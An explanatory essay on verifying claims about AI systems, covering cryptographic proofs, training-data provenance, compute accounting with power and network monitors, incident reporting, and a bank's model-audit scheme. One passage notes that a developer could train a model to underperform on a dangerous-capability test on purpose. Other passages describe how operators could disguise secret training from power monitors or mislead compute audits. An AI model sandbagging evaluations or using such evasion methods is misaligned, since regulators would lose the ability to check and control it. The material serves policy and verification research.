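| The training data excluded a given source | States it | In the EU, requires a summary of the data | Can find the source, but may miss it | Covers only the committed data |
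| The model has no dangerous capability | Reports tests | Requires large developers to assess some risks | Can find a capability, but cannot rule one out | Proves test scores only |
| The provider ran no other, undeclared model | States it | Can punish some false statements | Can search records and premises | Needs an account of every chip |
| The provider reported every serious incident | Lists the incidents the provider admits | Creates the duty and the penalty | Can search logs and question staff | Shows only that nobody altered the log |

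Verifiable computation can settle the claims about a test score and the source of an answer because both concern a computation that can be written down in full, in which a certain model produced certain outputs from certain inputs. The claims about training data, dangerous capabilities, undeclared models and incidents also depend on events outside the computation, or on everything the provider did.

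### False inputs

Suppose an AI company says that it did not train its model on anything from a certain newspaper. It makes a cryptographic commitment to its training files and proves that none of them match anything in the newspaper's archive. The proof may be valid even if the model learned from the newspaper's articles. The company might have trained on the articles but left them out of the commitment, paraphrased them so that they no longer matched the archive, or used text generated by another model that was trained on them.

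A proof of every training step would expose any files that the company left out, but nobody can yet produce one for a large language model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that no technical method exists for checking what developers claim about their largest training runs. It proposes that a developer commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure before the run, commit to intermediate values during the run, and prove randomly chosen steps when an auditor asks. The auditor's own device would also record the traffic between servers. Without that recording, all the evidence would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

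According to a June 2026 estimate, a working prototype was about 36 months away and would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, and many current models depend on both.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a chain of records that lets others check whether a given sample was in the training data. The full set of checks is possible only if the developer opens its training data, and people who reach a model through an interface can't make any of them. A newspaper could instead test the model from outside, usually by looking for articles that the model predicts unusually well. But *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that such tests failed when developers disguised their data. Models predicted real texts from their training data less well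 than simpler, artificial texts they had never seen. The paper proposes looking for the statistical style of a whole data set instead.

Other claims depend on somebody's judgement or on a physical experiment. Suppose a drug company says that a secret molecule passed a toxicity test. A business partner could ask the laboratory to repeat the test, but the company would first have to reveal the molecule to her. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this problem has no general solution. If a claim depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory, a doctor or the web, a zero-knowledge proof of it may be impossible, even if the checker spends a lot of time.

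If the source signs its answers, a drug company can prove that it holds a signed result for a molecule with the claimed properties, without revealing which molecule. Likewise, an employer could sign a statement of a loan applicant's salary, and the bank could prove that it used the signed figure. People then have to trust the signer, because an employer can sign a false salary.

### Tests that miss the harm

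A developer could prove that its model scored badly on a multiple-choice test about biological weapons. But someone trying to make a weapon might mainly need help working out why an experiment failed, which the test does not measure. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test on purpose. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe designing tests that withstand such training as a very difficult open problem. They also expect it to be difficult to list every worrying capability in advance.

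*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) concludes that a proof shows only that a computation satisfied a rule as somebody encoded it. If the encoded rule differs from what people wanted, better cryptography will not correct the mismatch.

Even a well-chosen test cannot show that a dangerous capability is absent, though a single dangerous answer proves that it exists. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 random prompts and gets no dangerous answers. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar prompts would produce one. A company that handles a million such prompts a day could still give nearly 300 dangerous answers daily, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Nobody can try every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

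*Position* (2026) argues that governments now demand assurances that tests cannot provide, such as the absence of hidden objectives or a limit on catastrophic capability. It adds that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings are too immature to fill the gap. California's SB 53, one of the paper's seven main cases, fits the argument only loosely, because it requires companies to describe and follow their own risk assessments, not to prove that a model is safe. But the argument applies to a company that announces that its model "cannot" help with a weapon. The company could more defensibly state who tested the model, how long they had and what they failed to get it to do, all of which an auditor could check.

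Some systems are so limited that anyone who reads their code can rule out certain dangers. For example, a bank's decision trees that can only output "approve" or "refuse" will never design a pathogen. They can still do harm, but of a kind that the bank and its auditor can count.

### Accounting for every chip

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how an inspector could establish that a country or company ran no large undeclared model. Their method, called compute accounting, tracks the use of AI chips, because a large model needs thousands of them for months and chips are harder to hide than files. The operator declares its data centres and what it used them for. An inspector then has to establish that:

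1. the operator did the work it declared;
2. the declared models and data comply with the rules;
3. the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
4. the operator has no hidden data centres.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as the weakest.

An inspector can account for chip-hours much as a financial auditor accounts for money. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second provide 28.8 million chip-hours in 120 days, just enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold. If the inspector can match 95% of those hours to declared work, the remaining 1.44 million would allow at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The accounts would therefore rule out the secret training of a frontier model in that data centre, but not of a smaller one.

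An operator could free up chips for secret work by exaggerating how long its declared work took. Inspectors would therefore rerun random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, estimate how long the whole should have taken, and compare that estimate with measurements such as power use. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence and suggest combining several.

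| Source of evidence | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Unsolved technical problems; owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | Needs research; some versions would work with existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and other physical signals | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers for the analysis |
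| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | In use for other treaties; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues thought determined operators could probably get round the three technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judged that most technical methods needed years of research, but pointed out that inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. They thought engineers could develop one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in less than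 two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allowed six to ten years for custom verification chips. These are different devices, but a government planning a treaty should not rely on the shorter estimate.

Experiments in 2026 made power measurements look more promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's electric current for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model to the current's pattern during permitted work (idling and inference). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows of prohibited training, even when the operator used one of five disguises. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

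The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine their readings or make them less sensitive. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records its "permitted" work, the monitor may also learn to classify training as normal and never raise an alarm for it.

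*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulations to test whether a facility's total power use can reveal AI training. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model with this disguise.

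Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes.

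Sensors and hashes cannot reveal undeclared data centres. To find those, Baker and colleagues would track samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. A company that rents its chips would also need its cloud suppliers to confirm how many chips it used.

Compute accounting is useless for the bank, because the bank could train another set of decision trees on a laptop. But a law could require every loan decision to come with a proof that the audited model made it. The bank could still own other models, but it couldn't lawfully use them to refuse anyone a loan.

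### Incidents and intent

Suppose the company that sells answers reports the warehouse worker's injury to New York too late. The 72-hour deadline runs from when the company knew enough, so investigators have to find out who knew what, and when. They will read emails and alerts, compare them with phone records, and question the engineers. If the company made a cryptographic commitment to its logs every night, investigators can also confirm that nobody edited the logs afterwards. However, this check would not reveal an incident that an engineer never recorded.

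A proof is even less able to show intent. Suppose a court establishes that the bank used an unaudited model in June. A manager may have chosen it because it refused more people from one group, or a technician may have loaded the wrong file. The penalty should differ between these cases, but a proof can't distinguish them because the computation is identical.

Outside records can help investigators estimate how many incidents a company has hidden. Suppose the company has reported 30 incidents, and investigators find 20 in records from hospitals, insurers and courts. If 15 of those 20 are among the reported 30, the company seems to report about three-quarters of its incidents, which suggests a total of about 40. This assumes the company is equally likely to report an incident whether or not outsiders can find it. It is probably more likely to report the ones they can find, since it knows somebody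 may ask about them, so the true total could be higher.

Employees are often the best source of information about what a company hides. Whistleblower protection is more likely to expose a secret training run on thousands of chips than a suppressed incident report, because many people must know about the run and perhaps only two or three know about the report. For incidents, investigators may depend more on the people injured, who have good reason to complain but may not know which company's model was involved.

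### The secrecy objection

One objection to relying on zero-knowledge proofs, even where they can settle a claim, is that they can make secrecy respectable. They also let whoever writes the statement to be checked, rather than the public, decide which comparison matters. A bank might prove that its approval gap is at most 3 percentage points, for example. A journalist may want to know how it treats single mothers, or applicants from one district, but she cannot check because she has neither the model nor its decisions.

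*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) gives reasons to take the objection seriously, although it is about transparency in general, not cryptography. It describes ten limits of transparency, including that disclosure may change nothing if the organisation is powerful enough to ignore embarrassment, and that people can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves. The paper treats an algorithmic system as an arrangement of people, institutions and software, and calls for critics to examine all of it. A proof about one calculation shows the public very little of that arrangement. *Transparent to whom* adds that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience, and few people can read the equations behind a proof.

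For a closed model, the alternative to a proof is usually an unchecked assertion. The bank was never going to publish its decision trees, so an applicant who receives a proof loses nothing and learns which model refused her. Ananny and Crawford also dispute that publication would be enough, and warn that full disclosure can harm vulnerable people. The bank's test data, for example, contains other customers' debts.

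This is a good reply for a private company with a legal right to keep its model secret. It is much weaker for a welfare office, which has no competitors and could often publish its rules. A proof might then replace disclosure the public would otherwise have received. Legislators could also be tempted to drop a regulator's right to inspect companies that supply proofs. Proofs should add to existing rights of access, and the statement they check should be public, in ordinary language as well as code. Journalists and applicants' groups could then object to the 3-point limit or ask for other comparisons.

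### The bank's combined scheme

The bank's claims and decisions would be much easier to check under a scheme that combined all four instruments. For example, a legislature could require lenders to publish their models' accuracy and the gap in approval rates between groups, and make it unlawful to refuse a loan without evidence that the audited model made the decision.

In January the bank publishes a model card. In it, the bank claims that the model correctly predicts, for at least 93% of borrowers, whether they will repay within a year, and that approval rates for two named groups differ by at most 3 percentage points. The bank also makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The auditor draws fresh cases only after these steps, and includes repayment records signed by a credit bureau. The bank proves the model's results on those cases, and the auditor signs the results together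 with the commitment and a hash of the card.

A woman with an income of 31,000 applies for a loan, but a clerk types 13,000 and the model refuses her. The bank's proof is valid, because the audited model does refuse an applicant with an income of 13,000. The proof comes with the application it covers, so she can see the mistake and contest the decision. The bank corrects the figure and runs the same model again, which approves her. An auditor checking the model would not have caught this error, and the bank had no reason to look for it.

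*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) models a similar procedure mathematically. A public log holds commitments to the applicant's data, the secret rule and the decision, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the three are consistent. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can give a judge her data, the decision and a message signed by the authority. The judging procedure is an algorithm that anyone can run to check the verdict. Such a procedure can settle a claim that the records don't match, but a complaint that the rule is unfair still needs a human judge.

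| Step | Whom people must trust | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The law fixes the duty and the penalty | The regulator, to enforce it | The bank can refuse to prove anything |
| The card states the claim | Nobody, since later steps test it | The bank can decide afterwards what it meant |
| The auditor picks the criteria and fresh data | The auditor and the credit bureau | The bank can choose an easy test |
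| A proof or TEE ties the result to the model in use | The proof system and its code, or the chip's maker and keeper | The bank can replace the model after the audit |
| The applicant can contest the decision | The court or ombudsman | Errors in her data stay in place, and nobody hears her objection to the rule |

The bank could use a TEE instead of proofs, preferably on a machine that someone else owns. For decision trees, proofs seem better, because each takes seconds and the bank makes far fewer decisions than a chatbot gives responses. Either way, the auditor must remain independent of the bank.

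If a branch employee tells some people not to bother applying, the scheme has no record of them, and the bank's figures may even improve. Investigators can discover this by sending people with similar finances to different branches, or by questioning staff.

### ZKMLOps

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes a design for part of this scheme, called ZKMLOps. Its main example is a four-stage audit in which a financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model, while keeping the model's weights secret.

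1. The institution's staff write a specification of what the audit is for, which model and stage it covers, which proof system they will use, and what weaknesses they accept.
2. The institution commits to a bundle containing the weights and the equations for running the model. A separate commitment fixes a set of approved inputs, which the regulator has validated.
3. It runs the model on an approved input and proves that the committed bundle produced the score.
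4. The auditor checks the proof and gets one of two results, "compliant" or "non compliant".

Generating a proof for a small credit-decision neural network with 7,800 weights took 0.74 seconds on an Apple workstation, and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Running the network alone takes under seven millionths of a second, so generating the proof takes about 100,000 times as long, but a lender can easily spare a second for a loan. The proof system would not withstand a large quantum computer, which its designers accept because they expect the evidence to matter for only five to ten years.

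According to the paper, its proofs shift trust rather than remove it. The auditor no longer has to trust the institution's word, but she relies on the proof software and on the commitment covering the right files. The proof also applies to an integer version of the network, which can differ from the original by up to 0.1%. If the cut-off for a loan is 0.5 and the original model gives an applicant a score of 0.5004, the two versions could reach different decisions.

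A more serious limit is what the paper calls the *deployment integrity gap*. The institution could prove the approved model's scores to the auditor while using a different model for customers. The designers suggest closing the gap with attested hardware, signed logs of which files the servers load, or a chain of hashes covering every input and output. In the bank's combined scheme, the proof that accompanies each refusal closes it. ZKMLOps could not supply that proof in the form its example describes, which accepts only inputs that the regulator has validated in advance and so excludes a new customer's application.

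The auditor must also check where the approved inputs came from and whether the institution proved the statement the regulator cares about. Calling the result "compliant" is therefore misleading, because it means only that the committed model produced the score. The institution could still be breaking the law with that model.

### Whether any law accepts such proofs

None of the AI laws in force in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a cryptographic proof about a model or accepts one as sufficient evidence of compliance. ZKMLOps is designed to suit the kind of evidence that the EU's AI Act calls for, but no regulator's decision supports that aim. The LexTech Institute suggests that such proofs may become a standard tool in AI regulation, but that lawyers, engineers and authorities would first have to agree on what counts as a valid proof in court. It adds that companies might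 lobby against a requirement because of the cost.

A 2024 EU regulation introduces zero-knowledge proofs for digital identity (Ramos Fernández, 2025, *Regulatory options for integrating zero-knowledge proofs into the European Digital Identity Wallet*). With such a proof, a person could show that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. The regulation does not cover claims about AI models, but it shows that legislators can write this technology into law.

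The proof of age also avoids much of the difficulty with false inputs, because a public authority has already vouched for the birth date. No comparable authority vouches for the bank's model. Until a law gives somebody that role, the bank could offer a proof to a court as technical evidence, but it would probably need an expert to explain which statement the proof covers.
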